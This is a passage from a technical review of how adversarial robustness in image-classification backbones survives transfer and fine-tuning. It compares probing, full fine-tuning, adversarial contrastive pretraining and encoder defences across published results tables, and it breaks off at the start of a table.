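Ordinary fine-tuning starts from the robust weights, whereas this experiment started from random ones. Shafahi and colleagues also tested starting from the robust weights, and the network still lost most of its robustness. They moved the robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10, trained the head alone for 10,000 iterations, and then trained all the weights for another 10,000. In a run with a penalty on feature drift that was too weak to have much effect, the model finished with 89.07% clean accuracy and 0.61% robust accuracy, compared with 72.05% and 17.70% for a frozen backbone.

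When the task changes, freezing everything except the head isn't always best for robustness. *CARTL* (2021) describes transfers from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With very few trainable layers, the model's low clean accuracy also limited its robust accuracy. Fine-tuning a few more layers raised both. Beyond that, clean accuracy kept rising but robust accuracy quickly fell to almost zero.

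Adversarially retraining only part of a network to make it robust also gives evidence about which layers matter most. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that including the earliest modules in the retraining was important on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the middle modules of a ResNet-50 also mattered a lot, and robustness was poor when the first two modules were not retrained. This fits the block-by-block result, although gaining and losing robustness may not depend on exactly the same layers.

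### Probing compared with full fine-tuning

Nern and colleagues compared three ways of adapting their two robust backbones on clean images: linear probing, full fine-tuning, and linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. The combined method trains the head first so that fine-tuning does not adjust the backbone to fit a random head. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-20.

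| Backbone and budget | New task | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Probing, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% | 93.9% / 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40% | 95% / 36% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Intel Image | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% | 89.2% / 27.1% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% | 98.5% / 44.5% |
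| ImageNet, 1/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% | 95.6% / 73.9% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Intel Image | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% | 93.9% / 85.9% |

With the CIFAR-100 backbone, probing gave the highest robust accuracy on every task. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning added 23 points of clean accuracy but reduced robust accuracy from 42.2% to 3.9%. The attack probably inflates the 42.2% figure, but not by nearly enough to explain the 38-point gap.

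With the ImageNet backbone, the order reversed. Full fine-tuning more than doubled robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 15.8% to 38.4%, and raised it from zero to 63.5% on Fashion-MNIST. On Intel Image, the three methods differed by at most 0.6 points. Clean accuracy also rose on all three tasks, so these models show no trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

The adversarial sensitivity scores after training mostly follow the same pattern.

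| Backbone | New task | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Probing, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 8.93 | 6.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 6.68 | 4.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 6.86 | 3.02 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 12.6 | 9.8 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 9.0 | 5.1 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

Full fine-tuning made the CIFAR-100 backbone three to nine times as sensitive as before. But it made the ImageNet backbone less sensitive on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, where robust accuracy rose. Clean training therefore doesn't always enlarge the feature shift. It doesn't control the shift, which may shrink if it starts out very large.

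A model with a lower score is not always more robust. When the team moved the CIFAR-100 backbone to CIFAR-10, the combined method gave a lower score than full fine-tuning but also lower robust accuracy. This is partly due to the heads, whose longest row of weights had length 4.42 after the combined method and 1.31 after full fine-tuning. Multiplying these lengths by the scores, as in the bound on the loss, gives 28.5 for the combined method and 11.7 for full fine-tuning. The measured gap between adversarial and clean loss was also larger for the combined method, at 14.1 compared with 8.7.

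### What could explain the reversal

The most likely explanation is that the ImageNet backbone had little robustness on the new images for probing to preserve, as its high sensitivity scores on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST indicate. Probing left those unstable features unchanged, while full fine-tuning could adapt the backbone to the enlarged images.

The effect of image size supports this. Probing reached 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to only 128 by 128 pixels, which is higher than either method that changed the backbone achieved at 256 by 256. Much of probing's poor result therefore probably came from how the team prepared the images. The paper gives no result for full fine-tuning at the smaller size, so it is unclear which method would have done better.

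The attack budgets also differ, and at the ImageNet backbone's budget of 1/255, even a model without adversarial training can resist some attacks. A fair test of whether robustness was inherited would require fine-tuning an ordinary ImageNet backbone in the same way and attacking it at the same budget. Without that comparison, the 38.4% may include robustness that did not come from adversarial pretraining. The Fashion-MNIST result raises the same doubt, because a rise from zero to 63.5% looks more like robustness gained than robustness preserved.

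Shorter training does not seem to explain why the ImageNet backbone had more robust accuracy after full fine-tuning than after probing. Nern and colleagues fully fine-tuned the CIFAR-100 backbone for 20 epochs in batches of 128, or about 7,800 updates on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They fine-tuned the ImageNet backbone for 10 epochs in batches of 32, or about 15,600 updates, which is twice as many. Both runs used an initial learning rate of 0.001.

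The two backbones also differ in size and in how they were trained. Because the experiment used only one of each, it cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the choice of dataset. Nern and colleagues found no correlation between the results of probing and those of full fine-tuning. They suggest that a high score before transfer may indicate that full fine-tuning will be needed for robustness. This is reasonable advice for deciding what to try, but it is based on only six combinations of backbone and task.

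### Robustness rises and then falls during fine-tuning

Comparing only finished models doesn't show how robustness changes during fine-tuning. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) studied 231 models and seven fine-tuning methods, measuring clean and robust accuracy every 50 updates at first and less often later.

Their backbone was an ordinary ViT-Base, pretrained without adversarial training on 14 million images from ImageNet-21k, and the attack was 15 steps of PGD at only 1/255. The study therefore shows how the slight robustness of an ordinary model changes during fine-tuning. It cannot show how quickly fine-tuning erodes robustness gained through adversarial training, and the team lists adversarially trained models as future work.

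On Caltech256, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 updates for bias-only tuning, LoRA, adapters and full fine-tuning. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% by update 400 and then fell to about 10%. Part of the early rise came from the head learning to classify the images. With 256 classes, a random head is right less than 1% of the time, and an image can count as robust only if it is classified correctly.

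Clean accuracy cannot explain the fall in robustness, because it was not falling. At the peak, at least a quarter of the model's correct answers withstood the attack, but by the end only about one in nine did. Li and colleagues attribute the early rise to general features from pretraining and the later fall to fragile features of the new task. The timing fits this account, though they did not measure the features directly.

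The study compared methods by plotting the clean and robust accuracy of every checkpoint and keeping those that no other checkpoint of the same method beat on both. These checkpoints form a Pareto frontier, and a larger area under it means a better balance between clean and robust accuracy. Besides LoRA, adapters and bias-only tuning, the study includes Compacter, a smaller kind of adapter, and IA3, which learns scaling factors for values inside the network.

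| Task | Bias-only tuning | Compacter | IA3 | LoRA | Adapters | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Caltech256 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

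The ranking depends on the task. Bias-only tuning was clearly best on the two CIFAR datasets, while Compacter was narrowly ahead on the other three. Li and colleagues write that linear probing and full fine-tuning underperformed on every dataset, but on Caltech256 both had larger areas than LoRA and adapters. Their text also seems to swap some percentages between datasets. Compacter's lead over the average method, recalculated from the table, was 24% on Caltech256 and 57.5% on Stanford Dogs, but the text gives these figures the other way round.

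The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy also varied by dataset. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy stayed fairly stable while the model gained its last two points of clean accuracy. On Caltech256 and the bird and dog datasets, it fell sharply over the last ten points. Li and colleagues think that harder tasks, such as telling 200 kinds of bird apart, force the model to rely on finer and more fragile details. Image size is another possible cause. CIFAR images are enlarged from 32 pixels wide to the 224 the backbone takes, so they have no fine detail for the model to learn.

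The area is an imperfect guide for a developer who plans to train until accuracy stops improving, because it includes the robustness of earlier checkpoints, which the developer won't use. The methods were also trained at different learning rates. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues searched for the best setting for each method and set the rate for LoRA to 50 times the rate for bias-only tuning. The ranking therefore reflects each method's whole training recipe, not just which weights it updates.

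### A toy model and its assumptions

Li and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why updating more weights should make a model less robust. The argument adapts a model by Tsipras and colleagues (2019). Its data resemble the earlier example, with one robust feature, $x_1$, and $d$ fragile features, each with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $y$ is the label. The pretrained classifier gives the robust feature a weight of zero and each fragile feature a weight of $1/d$. Fine-tuning adds another $1/d$ to the weights of $k$ fragile features.

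According to their calculation, the score for the correct class has a normal distribution with mean $(k+d)\eta/d$ and variance $(k+d)/d^2$. For 99% accuracy the mean has to be at least 2.33 standard deviations above zero, which requires

$$\eta \;\ge\; \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}} .$$

As $k$ grows, the required $\eta$ falls. Li and colleagues infer that full fine-tuning, where $k = d$, lets a model reach high accuracy with features that are each weaker and therefore easier to attack.

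The variance in this derivation is wrong. A feature whose weight rises from $1/d$ to $2/d$ contributes $4/d^2$ to the variance, but the calculation counts $2/d^2$, as if the added weight applied to a new, independent feature. The correct variance is $(d+3k)/d^2$, and the condition becomes

$$\eta \;\ge\; 2.33\,\frac{\sqrt{d+3k}}{k+d} .$$

This gives $2.33/\sqrt{d}$ both when $k = 0$ and when $k = d$. The two values must agree because updating all the fragile features in this model doubles every weight, which leaves all the predictions unchanged. For values of $k$ in between, the required $\eta$ is never below this value and is up to 6% above it.

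Even with the right variance, the model could not describe forgetting. The robust feature has zero weight before and after fine-tuning, so the classifier has no robustness to lose. Fine-tuning also cannot change $\eta$, which is a property of the data. If accuracy is exactly 99%, an attacker who can shift every feature by $2\eta$ reduces it to 1% for any $k$.

The experiments do not support a simple rule based on the number of weights trained either. Full fine-tuning updates every weight and adapters train about 2% as many, yet full fine-tuning had an equal or larger area on three of the five tasks. Linear probing trains the fewest weights and had the smallest area on three tasks. The toy model illustrates how a large number of weak features can together give high clean accuracy and fail together under attack, but to represent the loss of robustness, it would have to start with most of the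 weight on the robust feature.

### Robustness to corruption and natural change

Fine-tuning can also make models less robust to accidental image corruption, but this kind of robustness behaves differently from robustness to attacks. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested models under 15 common corruptions, including noise, blur and snow. These corruptions are not designed to fool a particular model, so withstanding them is weak evidence that a model would withstand an attack.

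Yamada and Otani moved ImageNet backbones to object detection on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and to semantic segmentation on ADE20K, in which a model labels every pixel. They measured the percentage of its performance on clean images that each model lost on corrupted images. With frozen backbones, noise reduced detection performance by 36.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and by 21.9% and 16.4% for two robust versions pretrained with artificially altered images.

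After full fine-tuning, the robust versions of ResNet-50 still did better than the ordinary one on detection and segmentation. A small Swin transformer without special robustness training did better still. On CIFAR-10 image classification, however, the ordinary ResNet-50 was the most robust. Yamada and Otani suggest that fine-tuning can erase robustness stored in the weights but not robustness that comes from the architecture. They compared only two kinds of architecture, so their explanation is plausible but not established as a general rule.

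There is only weak evidence that lower learning rates preserve more robustness, although they should, because the weights move less in a given number of steps. Yamada and Otani tested this with a ResNet-50 pretrained with another augmentation method, PRIME. On segmentation, the loss of performance under corruption did not fall steadily with the learning rate. It was 29.7% at the highest of three rates, 30.8% at half that rate and 26.1% at a quarter of it. On detection, the losses were 22.3%, 22.0% and 21.8%, a range of only half a point. Clean performance fell as the learning rate fell.

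A model can lose a smaller percentage of its score under corruption and still do worse on corrupted images. When Yamada and Otani applied PRIME during fine-tuning as well, the detector's loss under corruption shrank from 22.3% to 21.2%, but its score on corrupted images fell from 28.3 to 24.8 because its clean score had dropped from 36.4 to 31.5. On segmentation, the same change improved the score on corrupted images from 28.6 to 30.6 and barely affected the clean score.

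Yamada and Otani fully fine-tuned four adversarially trained ResNet-50s, with ℓ2 training budgets from 0.1 to 5, and tested them on corrupted images. The network with the smallest budget resisted corruption best on ImageNet but lost the largest share of its performance after fine-tuning, so the order of the models did not carry over. The paper presents this result under a heading stating that adversarially trained networks do not transfer robustness to downstream tasks, but the networks were not attacked, so the experiment does not measure how much adversarial robustness survived.

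Data can also change naturally, as when photographs come from a new source or drawings replace photographs. To test the effect of such changes, Li and colleagues trained models on one visual style and tested them on others. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose and then levelled off, whereas accuracy under attack had fallen steeply. Full fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on those styles, about 73%, and linear probing the lowest, about 61%. A developer who chose a method by this test could therefore pick full fine-tuning, which destroys the most adversarial robustness in some robust backbones.

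Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, did find a rise and fall under natural change, but in effective robustness, which is how much more accurate a model is on shifted data than other models with the same ordinary accuracy typically are. The effective robustness of pretrained models rose and then fell during fine-tuning, and on two of the four shifted test sets it had vanished by the end. Even as it fell, the models' accuracy on the shifted data kept increasing, whereas the models under attack in Li and colleagues' study were getting more images wrong.

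## Pretraining choices that affect how much robustness is kept

A laboratory that releases a backbone chooses the pretraining task, the data and whether to train against attacks, but it cannot control how others fine-tune the model. Most of the robust backbones described so far learned from labelled images. Many public backbones use self-supervised learning, which derives its training targets from the images themselves. Several teams have added adversarial training to this kind of pretraining and measured how much robustness carries over to the downstream task.

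### Adversarial pretraining on puzzles

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, pretrained networks on three self-supervised tasks. In Rotation, the network predicts how far an image has been turned. In Jigsaw, it predicts the order of shuffled patches, and in Selfie, it picks the patch that belongs in a masked spot. Adversarial pretraining works as it does for classification, except that the attack raises the loss on the self-supervised task.

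Pretraining and fine-tuning used the same CIFAR-10 images but different tasks. The first three blocks of a ResNet-50 started from the pretrained weights, and the remaining layers started from random values. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-20 at about 8/255.

| Fine-tuning | Rotation | Selfie | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, pretrained blocks frozen | 86.83% / 18.22% | 78.93% / 6.30% | 80.47% / 2.68% |
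| Adversarial, pretrained blocks frozen | 82.32% / 45.10% | 74.30% / 37.65% | 72.76% / 32.59% |
| Clean, all weights | 94.79% / 0.00% | 94.69% / 0.00% | 93.06% / 0.00% |
| Adversarial, all weights | 85.66% / 50.40% | 86.02% / 51.05% | 84.50% / 49.61% |

Fine-tuning all the weights on clean data left no measurable robustness, whichever pretraining task was used. Gentler fine-tuning might have preserved some, because these runs started at a learning rate of 0.1 and took about 90 epochs to reach their best clean accuracy. When the pretrained blocks were frozen, networks pretrained on Rotation kept almost seven times as much robustness as those pretrained on Jigsaw.

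Adversarially fine-tuning all the weights of a pretrained model gave up to 3.83 points more robust accuracy than adversarial training from scratch, which reached 47.22%. Little of that gain depended on adversarial pretraining, since ordinary self-supervised pretraining followed by the same fine-tuning reached 50.42% to 50.95%.

The networks pretrained on different puzzles also had partly different weaknesses. An attack computed on one fine-tuned model made that model misclassify about half the test images, but the other two misclassified only 37% to 40%. Averaging the three models' predictions raised robust accuracy to 54.64%, with 86.04% clean accuracy.

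### AdvCL and its four views

Contrastive learning is a self-supervised method that does not need a puzzle. The program makes two altered versions of each image, called views, for example by cropping it and shifting its colours. It then trains the encoder to give views of the same image similar features and views of different images dissimilar ones. If $z_i$ is the feature vector of view $i$, after a small extra network used only in pretraining, the loss for one image is

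$$\ell_{\mathrm{CL}} = -\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in P(i)} \log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/t)}{\sum_{k\in N(i)}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/t)} .$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, $P(i)$ contains the other views of the same image, $N(i)$ contains every other view in the batch, and the constant $t$ controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar features.

In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) based a method called AdvCL on this loss. It keeps the two ordinary views, $\tau_1(x)$ and $\tau_2(x)$, and adds two more.

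One of the views AdvCL uses is an adversarial image, $x+\delta$, for which five steps of PGD search for the change $\delta$ within 8/255 that most increases the contrastive loss. AdvCL perturbs the original image, which is what an attacker would alter after deployment, whereas earlier methods perturbed the cropped and recoloured views.

The other is a high-frequency view, $x_h$, which keeps an image's edges and fine texture. The program applies a Fourier transform, which separates slow changes in brightness from rapid ones. It then removes everything within a distance of 8 from the centre of the spectrum, where the slow changes lie, and transforms the rest back into an image. Fan and colleagues chose this view because earlier work had found that attacks concentrate on high-frequency components and that learning from these components improves accuracy on new images.

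These four views still leave a mismatch with the downstream task. Contrastive learning treats every image as a class of its own and pushes two photographs of cats apart, whereas a classifier needs them together. AdvCL therefore adds pseudo-labels. A separate network, already pretrained, computes features for each unlabelled image, and the k-means algorithm sorts the images into $K$ clusters. The cluster number $c$ then serves as a label. The encoder learns to predict it under attack, through a temporary linear head $W$, while also minimising the contrastive loss:

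$$\min_{\theta,W}\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell_{\mathrm{CL}}(\tau_1(x),\tau_2(x),x+\delta,x_h)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\left[\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(Wg_\theta(x+\delta'),c)\right].$$

The weight $\lambda$ balances the two parts. Because nobody knows how many classes a future task will have, the full version uses five values of $K$ from 2 to 500, gives each its own head, and averages their losses.

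Fan and colleagues also tested the components separately, using linear probing on CIFAR-10 and measuring robust accuracy under PGD-20 attacks. Attacking the original image instead of the two altered views helped by far the most, raising robust accuracy from 42.48% to 50.19%. Adding the high-frequency view raised it by only 0.26 points, which could be chance. The pseudo-labels raised robust accuracy from 48.89% to 50.45% and clean accuracy from 77.73% to 80.85%. The main version used clusters from a network pretrained on ImageNet, but ten clusters from a network trained only on CIFAR-10 worked almost as well.

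### AdvCL on a new dataset

When pretraining and linear probing both used CIFAR-10, AdvCL was about six points more accurate than supervised adversarial pretraining under PGD-20 (50.45% against 44.40%), but only 0.35 points more accurate under AutoAttack (42.57% against 42.22%). Its main achievement on this test was therefore to match supervised pretraining without human labels for CIFAR-10.

The backbones were then transferred to STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. RoCL and ACL are earlier forms of adversarial contrastive learning. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

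| Pretraining method | From CIFAR-10, linear probing | From CIFAR-10, adversarial full fine-tuning | From CIFAR-100, linear probing | From CIFAR-100, adversarial full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial | 54.70% / 22.26% | 62.78% / 33.10% | 51.11% / 19.54% | 55.85% / 29.18% |
| RoCL | 54.56% / 18.65% | 61.75% / 29.40% | 47.86% / 12.39% | 57.83% / 27.55% |
| ACL | 55.81% / 25.29% | 62.65% / 32.50% | 45.91% / 21.75% | 57.16% / 28.68% |
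| AdvCL | 63.73% / 25.74% | 63.52% / 34.70% | 50.71% / 20.86% | 61.56% / 30.51% |

AdvCL had the highest robust accuracy in three of the four comparisons, but with linear probing from CIFAR-10 it led because it classified more of the unaltered images correctly. About 40% of those correct answers stayed correct under AutoAttack, the same share as for supervised pretraining and less than ACL's 45%.

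The full fine-tuning in the table is adversarial, so its results combine robustness kept from pretraining with robustness gained during fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning on clean examples because they held, citing Chen and colleagues' result, that it cannot preserve a model's robustness. AdvCL is therefore for people who will freeze the backbone or do adversarial training themselves.

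### A theory of why a clean-trained head inherits robustness

In all these experiments, a head that had never seen an attacked image was still partly robust. Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, explain this with a mathematical model in which each input is a mixture of a few hidden features. The developer observes $z = Mx + \xi$, where $x$ lists the strengths of $d$ features, $M$ is a fixed rotation that mixes them, and $\xi$ is noise. Their main assumptions are:

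- Only about $k$ of the $d$ features are active (not zero) in any input, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. The features are independent and symmetric around zero, and active ones are never very weak.
- The noise is Gaussian, and small enough in each direction for a threshold to remove it.
- In supervised pretraining, the answer depends on a weighted sum of the features, and every feature matters.
- The network has one hidden layer with far more units than features. A unit passes on its input if it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise outputs zero. Each unit responds to a limited number of features, and the output layer is not trained freely during pretraining.
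- The attacker makes one gradient step of limited ℓ2 length, too small to switch units on or off in most cases.

Suppose there are 1,000 features, each with a weight of 1 in the answer, and ten are active in a given input. In a "purified" network, each hidden unit responds to a single feature. Only the units for the ten active features switch on, so an attacker can influence the output through ten weights. A change of length ε then moves the output by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2ε. In another network, each unit responds to a fixed block of ten features. If the active features lie in ten different blocks, the units that switch on also respond to 90 inactive features. The inactive features contribute nothing to the clean answer, so both networks are equally accurate on clean inputs. However, the attacker can now influence the output through 100 weights and move it by up to 10ε.

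Clean pretraining need not produce a purified network, in which almost all hidden units respond to one feature each. Xing and colleagues prove that many networks come close to the lowest possible clean loss while remaining easy to attack, whereas nearly minimising the adversarial loss forces the network to be purified.

Adversarial contrastive learning has a similar effect, mainly through pairs of different images. In a simulation, raising the number of features per unit from one to ten barely changed the clean loss on these pairs (0.740 to 0.742) but raised their adversarial loss from 0.829 to 0.987. The adversarial loss on two views of the same image did not change.

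The fine-tuning result applies to a new head trained on clean data over the frozen hidden layer. If every hidden unit is purified, an attack raises the downstream loss by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$, apart from a small error term. Clean pretraining has equally good solutions where the increase is of a larger order, but this does not prove that every cleanly pretrained network is fragile. The result also assumes perfect purification, which is slightly more than the theorem about adversarial pretraining proves.

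The downstream data must also contain the same hidden features, mixed by the same $M$. Xing and colleagues' experiments suggest how much this matters in practice. They pretrained ResNet-18 backbones on three datasets, one of them Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and trained a clean CIFAR-10 head on each backbone. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

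| Pretraining data | Ordinary pretraining | Adversarial, with labels | Adversarial contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% / 0.1% | 84.7% / 42.9% | 83.1% / 39.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6% / 0.0% | 64.9% / 10.8% | 74.9% / 18.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 84.0% / 0.1% | 32.3% / 13.1% | 77.4% / 15.0% |

Inherited robustness fell by more than half when the dataset changed, although the paper describes the CIFAR-100 results as similar to those for CIFAR-10. Contrastive pretraining did better than supervised pretraining on both measures in these transfers. This may be because features learned without labels are less tied to one set of classes, but the contrastive runs also had six times as many epochs of adversarial training.

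### When ordinary pretraining makes a model less robust

Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) found in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* that starting from an ordinary backbone can produce a less robust model than training from scratch. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of seven datasets, once from random weights and once by fine-tuning all the weights of an ordinary ImageNet backbone on clean images. The attack budget was 0.5, apparently half a step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, far below the budgets in the tables above. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then under ten steps of PGD, then under AutoAttack.

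| Dataset | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.62% / 40.23% / 5.61% | 89.78% / 15.70% / 1.04% |
| NICO (animals and other objects) | 81.29% / 53.45% / 13.06% | 94.27% / 28.33% / 5.57% |
| Flowers | 61.29% / 55.96% / 3.48% | 91.98% / 27.86% / 11.35% |
| Cars | 74.54% / 53.61% / 3.46% | 81.25% / 18.57% / 2.46% |
| Food | 74.52% / 28.24% / 2.45% | 78.93% / 22.30% / 0.20% |
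| CIFAR-10 | 95.44% / 57.33% / 18.61% | 95.54% / 1.34% / 0.41% |
| Alphabet (noisy letters) | 100.00% / 99.92% / 99.69% | 99.94% / 2.90% / 0.00% |

Under PGD, the models trained from scratch were more robust on every dataset, often by a wide margin. Under AutoAttack, most of that margin disappeared on the photographs, and the fine-tuned model was more robust on Flowers. The Flowers model trained from scratch kept 39.31% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 2.0 but only 3.48% under AutoAttack at a smaller budget of 0.5, so PGD was probably missing adversarial examples. The paper's statement that fine-tuned models did worse on every criterion is therefore too strong. Fine-tuned models were clearly less robust on CIFAR-10 and the letters, where pretraining added almost nothing to clean accuracy. On most of the other datasets, neither model was very robust.

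Zhang and colleagues trace the effect to fragile features that the fine-tuned model inherits from the backbone. They looked for single patterns that disturb a model's predictions on many images. Patterns derived from the pretrained backbone also clearly reduced the accuracy of models fine-tuned from it, even though fine-tuning had updated all the weights. The same patterns barely affected models trained from scratch.

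Inherited weakness tended to be greater when the new images differed more from ImageNet. On images of letters, a given change in the pixels moved the ImageNet backbone's features about 11 times as far as those of a network trained on letters.

Backbone size and pretraining data also affected robustness. Averaged over the seven datasets, accuracy under PGD attack rose from 16.71% with ResNet-18 to 29.64% with a network about 11 times as large, and clean accuracy rose too. Replacing 50,000 ImageNet photographs of animals with the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images raised accuracy under attack on Pets from 17.03% to 26.49%, but lowered clean accuracy from 75.91% to 62.85%.

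Adversarial pretraining had a much larger effect. After ordinary full fine-tuning, adversarially pretrained models had 75.44% accuracy under PGD on Pets and 66.10% on CIFAR-10, compared with 15.70% and 1.34% for the ordinary backbone. Clean accuracy stayed the same on CIFAR-10 but fell from 81.25% to 61.87% on Cars. Chen and colleagues' results of zero are consistent with these figures because Chen's attack could change each pixel about 16 times as much. Robustness to very small changes may survive clean full fine-tuning even when robustness to changes of the usual size does not. However, Zhang and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results for the adversarially pretrained models, and their other models were much less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD.

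### Repairing a public encoder once for many tasks

A developer who receives a fragile encoder can also make it robust before adapting it. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* proposes ZePAD, which aims to do this once for many tasks by combining three encoders. Two are public encoders pretrained with different self-supervised methods. The developer adversarially fine-tunes these two with an extra loss that keeps the distances between attacked images' features close to the distances between clean images' features. The developer trains the third encoder locally on clean images to preserve clean accuracy.

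For each new task, the developer freezes the encoders and trains a small head on each. The final prediction is a weighted average of the three heads' outputs. If a head's highest class probability is $m$, its weight is proportional to $m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$, so a head that is 95% confident counts about seven times as much as one that is 50% confident. The idea is that the clean encoder will be more confident on clean images and the other two on attacked ones.

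The main tests covered 11 public encoders. The attacker knew the original encoder but not the downstream task, and could change each pixel by 10/255. The table gives average clean accuracy, then average accuracy under attack. The adversarial tuning used only CIFAR-10 in the middle column and images from the downstream task in the last column.

| Downstream task | Unprotected encoder | ZePAD, tuned once | ZePAD, tuned for the task |
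|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 82.63% / 52.03% | 84.86% / 73.19% | 82.51% / 73.13% |
| Animals10 | 88.52% / 54.22% | 92.13% / 73.94% | 98.14% / 88.46% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 79.18% / 17.22% | 83.30% / 55.00% | 94.51% / 74.93% |
| ImageNet20 | 63.09% / 33.15% | 65.33% / 51.34% | 73.41% / 62.48% |
| SVHN | 66.41% / 13.11% | 77.12% / 59.47% | 94.59% / 86.97% |

A single round of tuning raised average clean and robust accuracy on all five tasks, although clean accuracy fell by up to 2.36 points for a few encoders. On STL-10, whose classes closely resemble those of CIFAR-10, it worked as well as tuning for the task. On house numbers, its robust accuracy was 27.5 points lower than with tuning for the task.

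These results show that ZePAD resists attacks prepared on the public encoder, which is a realistic threat, but they don't test attacks on the finished system. Even in the paper's "white-box" tests, the attacker knows the two public encoders but not their tuned weights or the local encoder. The paper reports no attack optimised against all three encoders and the weighting rule together, so its robust accuracies cannot be compared with PGD or AutoAttack results on a complete classifier.

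Past failures of such defences are a reason for caution about ZePAD. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), broke 13 published defences whose developers had already tried to tailor attacks to them. ZePAD has been tested less against tailored attacks. Its weighting rule may also be a weak point, because an attack that makes one head confidently wrong increases that head's influence.

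In an ablation with one encoder on Animals10, accuracy under attack was 35.46% for the unprotected encoder, 59.40% for three encoders without adversarial tuning, and 74.71% for the full system. About three-fifths of the gain thus came from adding encoders that the attacker had not targeted, and an attacker who took all three into account might remove much of it.

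## Fine-tuning methods that keep the backbone close to its robust state

Freezing a robust backbone protects its robustness but limits clean accuracy. Fine-tuning every weight on clean images raises clean accuracy but can leave almost no robustness. Several methods let the backbone change but limit the change by penalizing movement of the features, keeping a set of statistics from pretraining, restricting changes to one layer, or blending old and new weights.

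### Penalising changes in the features

Shafahi and colleagues adapted Learning without Forgetting, a method that Li and Hoiem developed so that a network could learn new tasks without losing old ones. The original method penalises changes in the network's outputs. Shafahi's team penalised changes in the features instead, because their earlier experiments had placed the robustness there. If $\theta_0$ stands for the robust pretrained weights, the new objective is

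$$\min_{W,\,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L(W g_\theta(x), y) + \lambda\,\|g_\theta(x) - g_{\theta_0}(x)\|_2\right].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for fine-tuning on clean images. The second increases as an image's features move away from those the robust backbone originally produced, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Training begins with a warm start that updates only the head for the first half of the 20,000 iterations. The second half updates all the weights except those of the batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each channel of the network's internal signal and divide by a standard deviation. If a channel's standard deviation were a quarter as large on the new images, updating it would amplify everything in that channel fourfold, including the effect of an attack. Freezing these layers avoids this, although the team did not test the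 choice separately.

Computing the robust features of every training image once and storing them saved time, but it ruled out random cropping and flipping. These alterations moved an image's features by about 5.5 on average, so the stored features would have been the wrong target.

The table shows results for transferring a robust CIFAR-100 backbone to CIFAR-10, with attacks at 8/255. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

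| λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Share of correct answers that survived |
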